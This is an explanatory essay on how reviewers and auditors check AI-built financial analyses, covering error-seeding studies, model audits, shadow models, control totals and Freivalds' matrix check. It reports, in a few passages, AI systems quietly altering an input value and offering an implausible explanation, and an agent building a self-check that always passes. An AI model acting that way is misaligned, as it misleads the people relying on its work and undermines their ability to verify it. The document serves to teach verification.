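An organization can give reviewers better feedback by planting errors in some of the work it sends them. It can also use the results to estimate how many real errors they missed, as software engineers have done since the 1970s. If a reviewer finds five of eight planted errors and ten real ones, the detection rate of 5/8 suggests that there were 16 real errors and that six remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they often are.

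### When the analysis comes from an AI

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people find flaws in an AI's work from its explanation alone. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television maker's sales data. The model Llama 3.1 had written and run the code, but the participants saw only a description of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code.

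Virk and Liu did a lot to discourage blind trust. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Still, participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, although noticing this requires knowledge of marketing, not statistics. Like people who review spreadsheets, they were better at noticing something wrong than something missing.

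One task asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this. Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and broke the explanations into separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw this version of the task noticed the flaw. When they also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it. The alternatives helped on some other tasks, and the groups were small, so the safest conclusion is that clear steps can expose a simple flaw.

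These detections were measured, but they don't give an overall rate to compare with 63%, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in such open-ended analyses. Llama 3.1 is also well behind current models. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be harder to see.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 90 participants each, in which people judged how accurate a chatbot's statements about website visits seemed. Participants saw either no explanation, the code, or citations that revealed the steps and results behind each number.

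Google's Gemini reported in one exchange that 31.30% of users gave up between placing an item in the cart and starting to check out. That figure is the difference between the 67.3% of all visitors who had put something in a cart and the 36% who had reached checkout. The arithmetic is correct, but a manager who can't see the steps could easily take 31.3% for the share of visitors with something in their cart who gave up, which was 46.5%.

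In the first experiment, every statement was correct, and people rated the statements as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some statements were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with either code or no explanation. Both effects are in the right direction, but a lower rating doesn't mean that the reader found the error, because someone may doubt a figure without being able to say what is wrong with it.

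### Does seeing the formulas help?

In the most direct test, *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students looked for eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Overall, they found about half the errors, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Students who read the spreadsheet on paper found more errors but took longer.

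This result doesn't mean the working is useless, because the students without formulas could still see the numbers on the page. Similarly, a lender who receives five loan ratios as pasted values, with 1.28 given as the lowest, can spot the error by seeing 1.16 for year 1, but couldn't if they received only the 1.28. On a single page, a reader can also redo many of the calculations, which would take far too long in a large workbook. Still, the experiment suggests that formulas help less than one might expect, perhaps because many people don't read them closely.

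No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors people find in the same AI analyses with and without the working. Law and colleagues come closest, but they measured ratings rather than errors found. Researchers could test this with a set of AI-built workbooks, including some correct ones to measure false alarms. Several experts would first inspect the workbooks independently to establish the real errors. Reviewers would then be randomly assigned to one of four versions: the answer alone, the answer with the AI's explanation, all the values without formulas, or the full workbook. Every reviewer would also get the original request.

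Panko's *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* recommends at least 30 to 50 people per condition, so four versions would need 120 to 200 reviewers. The reviewers should all have the same amount of time. Before learning the result, they should estimate how many errors they have missed. The researchers should report misreadings and implementation errors separately, because the formulas might help with only one of them.

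The comparison between the last two versions would matter most in practice. If reviewers with formulas again did no better than those with only the values, a lender could often accept a table of the five ratios, which is easier to get from a chatbot than a well-built workbook.

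## How financial models are audited and which steps need the workbook

Banks usually want a specialist to check the borrower's workbook before they lend to a large project. The practice is most developed in project finance, where the borrower repays the loan from the cash that a road, power station or hospital will earn. The bank has little else to claim if the project fails, so it bases its decision on a forecast from a spreadsheet called a *financial model*. A *model audit* is an independent check of that spreadsheet. Forvis Mazars' *Professional financial model auditing* cites data showing that auditors checked the models behind more than $1 trillion of energy and infrastructure deals in a decade.

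Model auditors disagree about how much of an audit requires reading formulas, so their procedure is a good guide to what a reviewer can do without seeing the formulas.

### Agreeing the scope and tracing the inputs

An audit starts with an agreement about how much the auditor will check. Operis, a London firm that specializes in project finance, sells two levels of service. In a high-level review, its consultants look for common errors in selected areas and check one revised version. In a formal audit, they examine the whole model and match every assumption to the project's documents. Only the formal audit comes with an agreed liability, which Operis typically caps at £5 million to £10 million.

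The agreement should also settle who may rely on the result. The borrower or an investor often hires the auditor, but the banks also want to rely on the opinion. Forvis Mazars' *Six criteria for selecting a professional model auditor* calls them "Reliance Parties" and notes that they may want the auditor to owe them a duty of care too. Informal reviews need the same clarity. *How to Review a Spreadsheet*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), warns that people may soon describe a colleague's quick check as an audit.

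The auditor then traces the inputs to their sources. *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (Croll, 2003) describes how reviewers in the City of London match the numbers in the model to the original documents. They also work from the documents to the model, which can reveal something the model left out. *The auditor's review of management spreadsheets* (Pickard, 2024) explains that a British auditing standard similarly requires auditors of company accounts to evaluate whether information from the client is accurate and complete.

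Auditors need to trace definitions as well as numbers. Forvis Mazars' *Financial Model Review* (2025) lists common errors in loan ratios, including a cash flow that doesn't match the financing documents. In the loan example, the auditor would check whether the contract defines cash flow as before or after tax, then confirm that 290,000 is that figure for year 1.

AI systems give auditors a new reason to trace inputs. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, had Claude build workbooks for five business problems and compared the results with workbooks they knew to be correct. They were very impressed, but in the longest problem, Claude Opus had changed one of the 101 data values. The change affected only the sixth significant digit of the result. When asked, Claude said it had altered the value to keep the optimization numerically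 stable. Grossman, who has expertise in optimization, and Hsu did not believe this explanation.

An auditor who copied the inputs from Claude's workbook into a second model would have copied the altered value too, so the two models' results would have matched.

### Mapping and reading the formulas

Next, software reduces the workbook to its distinct formulas. It draws a map with one character per cell: `L` for a label, `F` for a new formula and `>` for a formula copied from the left. A row mapped as `L F > > > >` has one formula to check, while `L F > > F >` has two, and the auditor must find out why the calculation changes partway along the row. Only three of the loan workbook's seven formulas are distinct, because the five ratios share one formula.

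Reviewers then read each distinct formula. Croll reports that a model usually has 1,000 to 10,000 or more, and that a review takes from 25 hours to many hundreds. Reviewers check cell references, signs, units and typed-in constants, and they run and test any macros (small programs inside the workbook). They may tick off every cell on a printed map. Croll's list of typical problems includes ranges that don't cover the intended cells, so reviewers should catch `=MIN(D3:D6)` at this step, although the inspection experiments showed that many people would miss it.

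The auditors then do a broader review, which Croll calls high-level. They check, for example, whether the balance sheet balances, whether the debt falls as the loan agreement requires and whether the accounts follow local rules.

### Rebuilding the loan calculation

Many auditors also build a *shadow model*, an independent version of the calculation that takes the same inputs and should give the same outputs. If the results differ, either model or both may be wrong, or the auditor may have misunderstood something important, according to ACT Wiki's *Shadow model*, a reference page for corporate treasurers. The auditor investigates every difference until it is corrected or explained.

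*Drivers of the Cost of Spreadsheet Audit* (Colver, 2011) describes three ways to audit a financial model. One of the Big Four accounting firms builds a new model from scratch. A smaller firm says it types the assumptions into its own standard model. Operis, where Colver was a director, independently rebuilds the revenue, costs, taxes, debt, equity and ratios.

Suppose an AI system reports 1.28 as the loan's lowest ratio and supplies nothing else. The auditor has the loan terms and the five cash flows, and can test the payment of 250,456 without using the usual formula. The auditor starts with the debt of 1,000,000, adds 8% interest each year and subtracts the payment. The balance falls to 829,544, then 645,452, 446,632, 231,906 and finally 3, which is zero apart from rounding, so the payment is right. The auditor then divides each year's cash flow by the payment and finds that the lowest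 ratio is 1.16, not 1.28.

To explain the difference of 0.12, the auditor can put likely mistakes into the shadow model. Averaging the ratios gives 1.35, and assuming that the borrower pays at the start of each year gives 1.25, so neither explains the reported figure. Leaving out year 1 gives the reported 1.28, but so does using an interest rate of 4.3%, so the auditor cannot tell from this test which one caused the difference.

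| | Shadow model | Year 1 left out | Interest at 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 250,456 | 250,456 | 226,524 |
| Ratios | 1.16, 1.28, 1.36, 1.44, 1.52 | 1.28, 1.36, 1.44, 1.52 | 1.28, 1.41, 1.50, 1.59, 1.68 |
| Lowest ratio | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

More decimal places would help, since the first mistake gives 1.2777 and the second 1.2802, but a slightly different interest rate would also give 1.2777. The payment is more useful because if the AI used 250,456, the interest rate is not the problem. The list of ratios narrows the search further. If it has all five, including 1.16, the mistake is in the last step, and if it has only four, the AI dropped the year before that step.

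Even then, the auditor should check the contract before calling this a mistake, because the test may not begin until year 2. In that case, the AI is right and the shadow model is wrong.

Some auditors rely mainly on this comparison of outputs. Ettema, Janssen and de Swart (2008), in *Spreadsheet assurance by "control around" is a viable alternative*, describe an approach they developed at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam, in which the auditor looks at intermediate calculations only where the outputs differ. They estimate that an experienced auditor needs about three minutes to inspect a formula, or 25 to 75 hours for a moderately sized workbook with 500 to 1,500 distinct formulas. A rebuild can need far fewer formulas. In their example, a model of a telecommunications network takes three formulas in a modeling language but at least 23 distinct formulas in a workbook, because each of the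 20 years has its own sheet.

The rebuild needs checking too. One of those three formulas, as printed, calculates the cash flow without adding up the network's routes or using the price per byte that the example gives. These may only be slips in an illustration, but an auditor who made them in a real shadow model would waste time looking for the fault in the client's workbook.

### Sensitivities and latent errors

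Once the figures agree, the parties run *sensitivities*, recalculating the model with different interest rates, costs, revenues or start dates to see how the deal would perform. In a formal audit, Operis checks whether the outputs change correctly with the new inputs.

A shadow model is also most likely to expose a latent error in these runs. Suppose the loan workbook's last formula is `=MIN(D2:D5)`, which leaves out year 5. Year 1 still has the lowest ratio, so the workbook and the shadow model both give 1.16, and the auditor finds no difference to investigate.

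Later the borrower revises the forecast, raising year 1's cash flow to 310,000 and lowering year 5's to 280,000. The lowest ratio is now 1.12, in year 5, so the loan should fail, but it passes because the workbook shows 1.24.

To reveal this, the auditor needed a scenario in which year 5 was the worst year. Running both models at a higher interest rate would not have worked, because every ratio would have fallen and year 5's would still have been the highest. Ettema and colleagues call the choice of scenarios crucial and suggest changing inputs one at a time, in combination and at random. For the loan, five scenarios, each with a different worst year, would expose any single year missing from the range. No auditor can be as thorough with a model that has hundreds of inputs.

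AI agents produce latent errors of this kind. In the MBABench-2.0 tests described earlier, only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly on the daily ten-year forecast task. But Poeltl and colleagues found that the agent had typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon, and that its workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. A shadow model run only on the original inputs would have matched all 130 answers.

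### Issues, revisions and the opinion

The auditor reports problems and leaves the client to fix them, so that no auditor checks their own work. Operis sends a plain-English report that ranks the issues by severity and states which audit tasks remain. A manager reads the whole report first, because queries from different team members may have the same cause.

The client then sends a corrected workbook and the auditor checks it again. In the 75 audits that Colver analyzed, the auditors saw an average of 8.1 versions of each model. Some clients needed several attempts to fix a problem, and sometimes the deal itself changed. Each additional version was associated with extra hours equal to about 6.5% of an average audit, while the number of distinct formulas had almost no relationship with the hours. That second result comes from a firm that rebuilds models, and it might not hold for one that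 reads every formula.

Once the issues are settled, the auditor issues an opinion on one version of the file, which the report identifies by details such as its name, date and size. Operis says the purpose is to confirm that the spreadsheet is consistent with the agreements behind the deal, not to judge whether the deal is good. An auditor could confirm that the loan's lowest ratio is 1.16 without judging whether the borrower will earn 290,000 in year 1. The opinion may also list known defects, since some lenders accept a few to close a deal. ICAEW's guide states that no review can prove a spreadsheet free of errors, although Operis describes its goal as a model that is "100% accurate".

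Anyone can use the title "model auditor", because nobody regulates it. Forvis Mazars' *Credible model audit for the AI era* proposes two international standards as a minimum. ISAE 3000 covers assurance on information other than historical financial statements, and Forvis Mazars says following it makes clear what the auditor checked and how much assurance the opinion gives. ICAEW's guide also suggests ISAE 3000 as a possible basis for a formal spreadsheet review. The second standard, ISQM 1, requires a firm to run a quality management system across all its work.

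The proposal is reasonable, because a lender can't otherwise tell what an unregulated auditor did. It would also suit Forvis Mazars, since accounting firms already audit 75% of these deals by value and are used to working under such standards. Neither standard is specific to spreadsheets, and a firm could follow both standards whether it reads the cells or rebuilds the model.

### The dispute over method

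Forvis Mazars prefers rebuilding a model to reviewing it cell by cell. Its *Professional model audit* argues that nobody can be sure a reviewer who has read every cell has found every error, even if a second reviewer reads them too. The firm's auditors put the client's inputs into a template model and compare the two models. Any discrepancy shows that there is a problem, and the auditors investigate until the models fully reconcile.

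BDO, another accounting firm, favors reading every cell. BDO's *Financial Modelling & Assurance Services* (2024) argues that rebuilding alone will miss latent errors. These may come to light too late, because a model's inputs can change during bidding, financing and the years of operation. BDO's reviewers also recalculate the areas where errors are common, such as interest and ratios.

Each firm sells the method it recommends, and neither supports its case with error counts from its own audits, though both have good arguments.

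Forvis Mazars is right that a rebuild gives a clearer warning. A report of no errors looks the same whether the model was perfect or the reviewer stopped paying attention. A difference of 0.12 between the original model's result and the rebuilt one's is harder to overlook. Rebuilding also catches errors that no single formula reveals. Operis gives the example of a cost that the model deducts twice, on two different sheets. Each formula is fine by itself, so if different people review the two sheets, neither may notice. A rebuilt model that deducts the cost once will produce a different profit.

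But a match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the two models may share a wrong input, as with the value that Claude changed, or a wrong interpretation. A shared misinterpretation is a real risk when Ettema and colleagues build shadow models, because they base them partly on the client's spreadsheet and on conversations with its users.

BDO is also right about latent errors, as `=MIN(D2:D5)` shows, and they matter a great deal in project finance. Croll notes that lenders may use the audited model to test the borrower's finances for more than twenty years after the deal closes, so the inputs have plenty of time to change. But BDO's argument is strongest against a rebuild that the auditor tests on a single set of inputs. Good scenarios expose some latent errors, and reading the cells doesn't catch all the others, because reviewers also miss errors in plain view.

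Colver adds two practical arguments for rebuilding. Formula inspection is boring, so firms that depend on it struggle to keep experienced staff. It is also poorly suited to revisions, because inserting one row near the top of a sheet can alter every formula on it. Some auditors who inspect formulas therefore forbid changes in the week before signing. Clients care about this because they have an average of 8.1 versions to get through.

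Croll takes Panko's research to show that cell-by-cell inspection is almost the only systematic way to find errors, while Forvis Mazars cites it as evidence that inspection may find only about half of them. Colver points out that Panko gave equal weight to inspection and to testing with data, and that rebuilding the model is arguably a form of such testing.

The firms differ less in practice than their advertising suggests. BDO recalculates key figures, Forvis Mazars inspects cells as a complementary procedure, and Forvis Mazars' training slides list both techniques. A client should want both for a workbook that people will use for years. Reading the formulas matters less if someone will use the answer only once, because an error that affects results only when the inputs change does no harm if they stay the same.

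### ICAEW's checklist for AI-built models

ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) lists 13 things to check in a workbook that an AI system has built. Most of these checks require the file.

| What to check | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| All core sections are present, such as assumptions and scenarios | Workbook |
| There are no hidden sheets, rows or columns | Workbook |
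| There are no unintended links to other files | Workbook |
| Inputs and outputs are easy to tell apart | Workbook |
| Formulas contain no typed-in numbers | Workbook |
| Formulas are consistent across months or years | Workbook |
| Key formulas are not too long or complex | Workbook |
| Built-in checks exist and work in every period | Workbook |
| The balance sheet balances without a forced figure | Results to see that it balances, workbook to see how |
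| Debt schedules are complete and no debt goes negative by mistake | Results for each period |
| The forecast respects limits such as factory capacity | Results for each period, and the limits |
| Depreciation is reasonable | Results for each period, and the cost and life of the assets |
| Major assets and liabilities don't go negative without a reason | Results for each period |

Of the 13 items, eight need the workbook, four need only inputs and results, and the balance sheet check needs some of each. The four that don't need the workbook still require results for every period, so a reviewer who has only "1.28" can't check any of the 13.

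Several of the items that need the workbook concern how easily other people can read and update the file, so losing them is less serious than you might expect from their number. Inconsistent formulas are more serious because they can make the current answer wrong, and ICAEW describes AI as notorious for changing formulas partway through a forecast. A reviewer without the file could still catch such a change by recalculating each year and comparing the results.

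Asking the AI to go through the list is a poor substitute for opening the file. Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, told ICAEW that an AI gave him a wrong answer when he asked it to check something in a workbook, then promptly took it back when he pointed out that the file did contain external links. Checks that an AI builds into its own workbook can be just as weak. In one MBABench-2.0 attempt, the agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast fell between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is always true of an average.

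The checklist's 13 items also omit tracing the inputs to their sources and comparing the model with the original request, although misreading was the most common cause of wrong answers in that benchmark. A loan workbook that ended in `=AVERAGE(D2:D6)` could therefore pass every item.

### What the auditor needs when the cells are gone

Without the workbook's cells, an auditor can't map or read the formulas. The auditor can still, to varying degrees, agree the scope, trace the inputs, build a shadow model and log the differences.

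Without the workbook, an auditor can do only part of the sensitivity testing. The auditor can run any scenario in the shadow model, but comparing the results requires the AI to apply its original calculation to the new inputs, and that calculation may no longer exist. Retesting is also less reliable. With a workbook, comparison software can confirm that a client who corrected one formula changed nothing else. If an AI corrects a number without showing its working, any part of the calculation may have changed, so the auditor has to treat each revised answer as a new model.

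For the remaining steps, the auditor needs three things from whoever supplies the analysis. One is a list of the inputs the AI used, which may differ from those it received. For the loan, the list contains the amount, the interest rate, the number of payments and the five cash flows.

Another is a written specification of what the calculation should do, which has to come from the request and the contract, not from the AI's account of its method. Suppose the AI reports 1.35 and says it calculated "the loan's average cover ratio", when the request was for something else. An auditor who builds a shadow model from that description will also get 1.35, so comparing the two models won't reveal the error. Croll observes that most financial models have no specification, so someone may have to write one for the audit.

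The auditor also needs enough intermediate results to find where a difference arises. For the loan, the payment and the five ratios are enough. For a larger model, it is sensible to ask for the blocks that Operis rebuilds, which are yearly figures for revenue, costs, taxes, debt and equity, along with the final ratios. If revenue and costs agree but taxes don't, the auditor can start with the tax calculation. It is best to request these figures along with the answer.

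Even with all this, a full rebuild can take as long as doing the analysis by hand. Rebuilding the loan takes a few minutes, but rebuilding the longest MBABench-2.0 task would take an estimated 33 hours. When a rebuild would take that long, many reviewers will rebuild only the blocks that could change the decision and use quicker tests for the others.

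## Testing an answer from its inputs and outputs

A reviewer who lacks the resources to rebuild an analysis can run an *output-only test*, which uses the inputs and the answer but none of the working. When companies moved their accounts from ledgers to computers in the late 1950s and 1960s, auditors argued over how much such tests could establish. In a ledger, an auditor could trace each total back through its entries. A computer took in punched cards and printed a result, which left the auditor in much the same position as the lender who receives only "1.28".

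### Around the computer or through it

The cheapest response was to check the computer's results without examining its program. An auditor could take a sample of time cards, calculate each employee's pay by hand, and compare the results with the printed payroll. Auditors called this *auditing around the computer*. Davis (1968), in *Auditing & EDP*, a guide for American accountants, compares the program in such an audit to a "black box". The auditor infers what happens inside from the inputs and outputs.

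Davis thought this could work for simple systems that print detailed results. It is harder when a system prints only a summary, such as "1.28", because the auditor can't find the individual items in it. The method also misses any fault that doesn't affect the sampled output. Davis describes a payroll program that ran well for several years, then failed when it had to change the surnames of two newly married employees whose records were next to each other in the file. An auditor could not have found that fault by checking earlier payslips.

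Lainhart and Snyder (1977), who worked for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government, were harsher. In *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems*, they considered this the most widely used method and the least effective. They argued that an auditor who reconciles inputs with outputs learns only that information went through the system and came back in a particular form. If the system rejects a transaction, the auditor doesn't learn why, or what happened to it afterward. If an input produces no output, the auditor can't tell where the system lost it. Normal transactions also never trigger the controls meant to stop bad ones, so the auditor doesn't find out whether those controls work.

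Some of these objections matter less to the lender. The GAO auditors had to know where a system lost data because they wanted to recommend improvements to it. The lender has to accept or reject one figure, and a missing year is a reason to reject it wherever the year was lost. The objection about normal transactions still applies, because five ordinary cash flows don't show how an AI system would handle a blank cell or a year of losses.

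Auditors could instead audit *through the computer* by testing the processing itself. One way was to use a *test deck*, a set of invented transactions, some normal and some irregular, for which the auditor had already calculated the right results. The auditor ran the deck through the client's program and compared its output with those results. A lender could test an AI system the same way with a dozen invented loans, including one with a missing year and one whose worst year comes last.

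Test decks have two weaknesses that apply equally to testing AI. Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), an accounting firm's manual, says that auditors test for the problems they have thought of, while "what will go wrong is what is not expected". Lainhart and Snyder add that a test deck is normally run separately, and that computer operators took special care with "the auditor's run".

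An *integrated test facility* avoids the separate run. The auditor sets up a fictitious employee or division in the client's real files and sends test transactions through alongside the real ones. This tests the system during its normal work, but someone has to remove the test transactions from the accounts and make sure the system doesn't print a paycheck for the fictitious employee. Lainhart and Snyder rated this the most thorough method but the least used, because adding it to a working system meant redesigning nearly all of it. Their own proposal needed only two small programs. One split the test transactions from the real ones, so that both went through the same processing in separate files, and the other merged the results at the end.

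In *parallel simulation*, the auditor writes a second program to do the same job as the client's, runs the client's real data through both and investigates the differences. Later auditors do much the same with a shadow model. Touche Ross liked that the method could cover whole days or weeks of transactions instead of a 1% sample, but warned that real data may contain none of the unusual cases.

AI makes the integrated test facility, which mixes fictitious records with real ones, the easiest of these tests to run. A bank that asks a system to assess 200 loans in one request can add a few fictitious borrowers whose lowest ratios the bank already knows, then delete those rows from the results. If the system ignores every borrower's first year, its answer will be wrong for a fictitious borrower whose lowest ratio was in that year. Because the system processes the fictitious loans in the same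 request as the real ones, they are better evidence about those 200 answers than a test on another day would be. They still can't prove that the system handled every real borrower the same way.

### Record counts, control totals and hash totals

Companies also had a simple protection against losing data on the way into the computer. Before handing over a batch of documents, a clerk counted them and added them up. The computer did the same, and someone compared the results. Helms and Mancino (1998), in *The Electronic Auditor*, distinguish three kinds of batch total:

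- A *record count* is the number of documents processed.
- A *control total* is a sum that means something in its own right, such as total cash sales.
- A *hash total* is a sum that is useful only as a check, such as all the customer account numbers added together.

Davis describes a firm whose branches mailed payroll data to a central computer on decks of up to 300 punched cards. The first card in each deck gave the number of cards and the total hours worked. The computer recalculated both, and if either figure differed, the firm held back the paychecks until it resolved the error.

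The table shows these checks applied to the loan. The hash total is the sum of the year numbers, 1 to 5. In the third case, the AI counted 15,000 of year 2's cash in year 1, perhaps because a customer's payment fell close to the year end.

| | Record count | Total cash flow | Hash total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 5 | 1,690,000 | 15 | 1.16 |
| Year 1 left out | 4 | 1,400,000 | 14 | 1.28 |
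| 15,000 moved from year 2 to year 1 | 5 | 1,690,000 | 15 | 1.22 |
| Average instead of lowest | 5 | 1,690,000 | 15 | 1.35 |

All three checks catch the missing year, but on a longer list one check can catch an error that the other two miss. Suppose customers 4417 and 4471 each owe 900, and an AI reads 4417's balance twice and skips 4471. The record count and the control total are both right, but the sum of the account numbers is too low by 54.

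None of the checks catches the averaging error, because the AI used all the right data but processed it incorrectly. They also miss most misreadings, because control totals test only the data.

The totals also have to come from the calculation that produced the answer. If the lender asks afterward how many years the AI used, the AI may just count the rows in the file and reply "five". It is better to ask in the original request for the count and total of the rows used in the final figure, and better still to have the code print them.

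### Errors that offset one another

The third case in the table passes every check on totals because its two errors cancel. Year 1 is 15,000 too high and year 2 is 15,000 too low, which makes both years 305,000. The lowest ratio is then 1.22, so the loan passes when it should fail.

Errors can also cancel out in the answer itself. Suppose an AI assumes that the borrower pays at the start of each year, which reduces the payment to 231,904, and also deducts 21,500 of tax from year 1's cash flow, although the contract measures cash flow before tax. The two mistakes move the ratio in opposite directions, and 268,500 divided by 231,904 is 1.16, which is the correct answer. Testing the answer alone therefore won't reveal either mistake.

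Like any latent error, this one does no harm if the lender uses the figure only once. But if next year's tax bill is different, the two mistakes will no longer cancel out.

A reader can catch offsetting errors by checking smaller pieces of the analysis. The moved 15,000 doesn't change the total of the five cash flows, but it shows up in a year-by-year comparison. The lender can't detect the wrong payment from the ratio of 1.16, but can test the payment separately. The contract requires payments at the end of each year, and with payments of 231,904 the borrower would still owe about 108,840 after year 5.

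### Outside figures and plausible ranges

An AI can process every row it receives and still give a wrong answer if the rows themselves are wrong. To catch this, Davis suggests comparing the output with figures from outside the computer department, such as a physical count of the stock or an independent rough estimate. Touche Ross also recommends asking the people concerned, for example by writing to customers to confirm what they owe.

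The lender might compare the AI's total cash flow with the total in the company's approved business plan. If the plan gives 1,690,000 and the AI used 1,400,000, the gap is 290,000, which is exactly year 1's cash flow. A gap that matches a single item strongly suggests that the item was left out. But the plan's total has to be calculated independently, because if the company's staff used the same AI to add it up, the two totals could agree only because both contain the same mistake.

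When no exact figure is available for comparison, a reviewer can still check whether values fall within reasonable limits. Touche Ross suggests looking for negative, zero or unusually large balances. Davis describes a company that received more than 15,000 replies to a market survey and decided not to pay a second person to check the punched cards. Instead, it ran a program that looked for impossible codes, such as a 3 in answer to a yes-or-no question, as well as missing answers and inconsistent replies to three control questions. This was a sensible way to save money because a few wrong cards wouldn't change the results of a survey that size. In a loan test, however, the decision depends on the single lowest year, so one wrong row can reverse it.

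General limits would not have helped the lender anyway, because a rule that ratios should lie between 0.5 and 3 accepts both 1.28 and 1.35. Such limits are good for catching misplaced decimal points and payments four times too large, like the one to Sutter County.

A limit worked out from the loan itself is much tighter. The lowest of five ratios can't be higher than any one of them. Year 1's ratio is 290,000 divided by 250,456, or 1.16, so the lowest ratio is at most 1.16. The AI's 1.28 is wrong, and 1.35 would be too. The lender needed only one division to show this, and didn't need to know what the AI did.

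The choice of year matters, because dividing year 3's cash flow by that year's payment would have given 1.36, which would not have refuted the answer. The lender should start with the year that looks worst, which here is the year with the lowest cash flow, because the payments are equal.

Confirming an answer takes more work than refuting one. If the AI had reported 1.16, year 1's ratio would show that the lowest ratio is no higher than that, but the lender would still have to check that no other year is lower. With five equal payments, the lender can check this by glancing at the cash flows. On a 30-year loan with monthly payments that vary, the lender might be able to refute the answer with a single division but could need 360 divisions to confirm it.

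*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes Manuel Blum's *program checkers*, small programs that examine another program's output. An output that a checker rejects is definitely wrong, but one that it accepts may still be wrong. Blum also required a checker to run faster than the program it checks, since a slower one may be impractical.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

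For some problems, though, a quick check can confirm an answer completely or almost completely. Chen and colleagues mention systems of linear equations. Solving one takes many steps, but anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equations.

The loan payment is another example. When the auditor rolled the debt forward earlier, five annual payments of 250,456 left a balance of only 3. This check is very sensitive because each 1 missing from the annual payment adds 5.87 to the final balance. A balance of 3 therefore means the payment is about half a unit too low, which is just rounding. The payment calculated at a 4.3% interest rate would instead leave about 140,000 unpaid.

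Checking large tables requires a cleverer method, which Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It checks a *matrix product*, the result of multiplying one table of numbers by another. Business models contain many of these. For example, a table of units sold by each branch, multiplied by a table of prices in each quarter, gives each branch's revenue in each quarter.

Suppose the North branch sells 1 unit of product X and 2 of product Y every quarter, and the South branch sells 3 of X and 4 of Y. X costs 5 in the first quarter and 6 in the second, while Y costs 7 and then 8. North's revenue is 19 in the first quarter and 22 in the second, and South's is 43 and then 50. An AI reports three of these revenues correctly but gives South's second-quarter revenue as 51.

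The reviewer tosses a coin for each quarter to decide whether to include it, then adds up each product's prices over the chosen quarters. The reviewer multiplies these totals by the units sold to get the revenue each branch should have over those quarters, and compares the results with the AI's figures.

| Quarters chosen | South's revenue from units and prices | South's revenue according to the AI | Result |
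|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Match |
| First | 43 | 43 | Match |
| Second | 50 | 51 | Mismatch |
| Both | 93 | 94 | Mismatch |

To check whether A × B = C, where all three are matrices, a reviewer can pick a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*. If C is correct, the two always match. If C is wrong anywhere, the chance that they match is at most one half. To see why, take a column of C that contains an error, and pair up the choices of *r* that differ only in whether they include that column. If both choices in a pair gave a match, subtracting one from the other would show that the column was correct. So at least one choice in every pair must expose the error.

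Each repetition with fresh coin tosses halves the risk, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1/2ᵏ after *k* rounds and less than one in a million after 20. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while each round of checking takes at most about three million.

The reviewer must toss the coins after receiving the answer, so that the errors can't depend on the selection. The guarantee then holds however the errors arose, whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI produced the table.

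Freivalds' method can also catch offsetting errors. If the AI moved 5 of a branch's revenue from one quarter to another, the branch's annual total would stay the same, so a check that included every quarter would miss the error. A random selection of quarters includes exactly one of the two half the time, and then the figures don't match. But the method only checks the multiplication. If the AI used last year's prices and the reviewer copies them from its file, every round will still match.

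### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, a quick check settled a cryptography question that had been open for decades. Many digital signatures rely on *elliptic curves*, and the American standards agency NIST published a standard set in 2000. The random-looking curves in that set come from *seeds*, 160-bit numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had picked seeds that produced weak curves.

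According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation anyone had was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had made the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither Solinas nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the details, so nobody could test the story.

Claude found that the seeds came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing a separate program that follows the same steps. If the program starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and splits the output into 20-byte groups, the 1,842nd group is the seed of the curve P-256. Four other starting times between May 1997 and April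 1998 produce the seeds of the other four curves in the same family.

A reader can accept this result without knowing how Claude searched. A 160-bit seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, so a search through a trillion candidates would have less than one chance in 10³⁶ of finding a particular seed by luck, and five such matches could not plausibly be coincidence.

The recipe produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why the others went unused. The matches alone therefore don't rule out that the NSA could have steered the choice, but Valsorda makes a strong argument against it. He calculates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or barely 30 bits of freedom. The technique that worried some experts could have used 70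 bits. Anyone can check where the seeds came from by running a short program, but the conclusion that there is no backdoor also depends on what Valsorda assumes an attacker would need.

### Why forecasts and judgments are different

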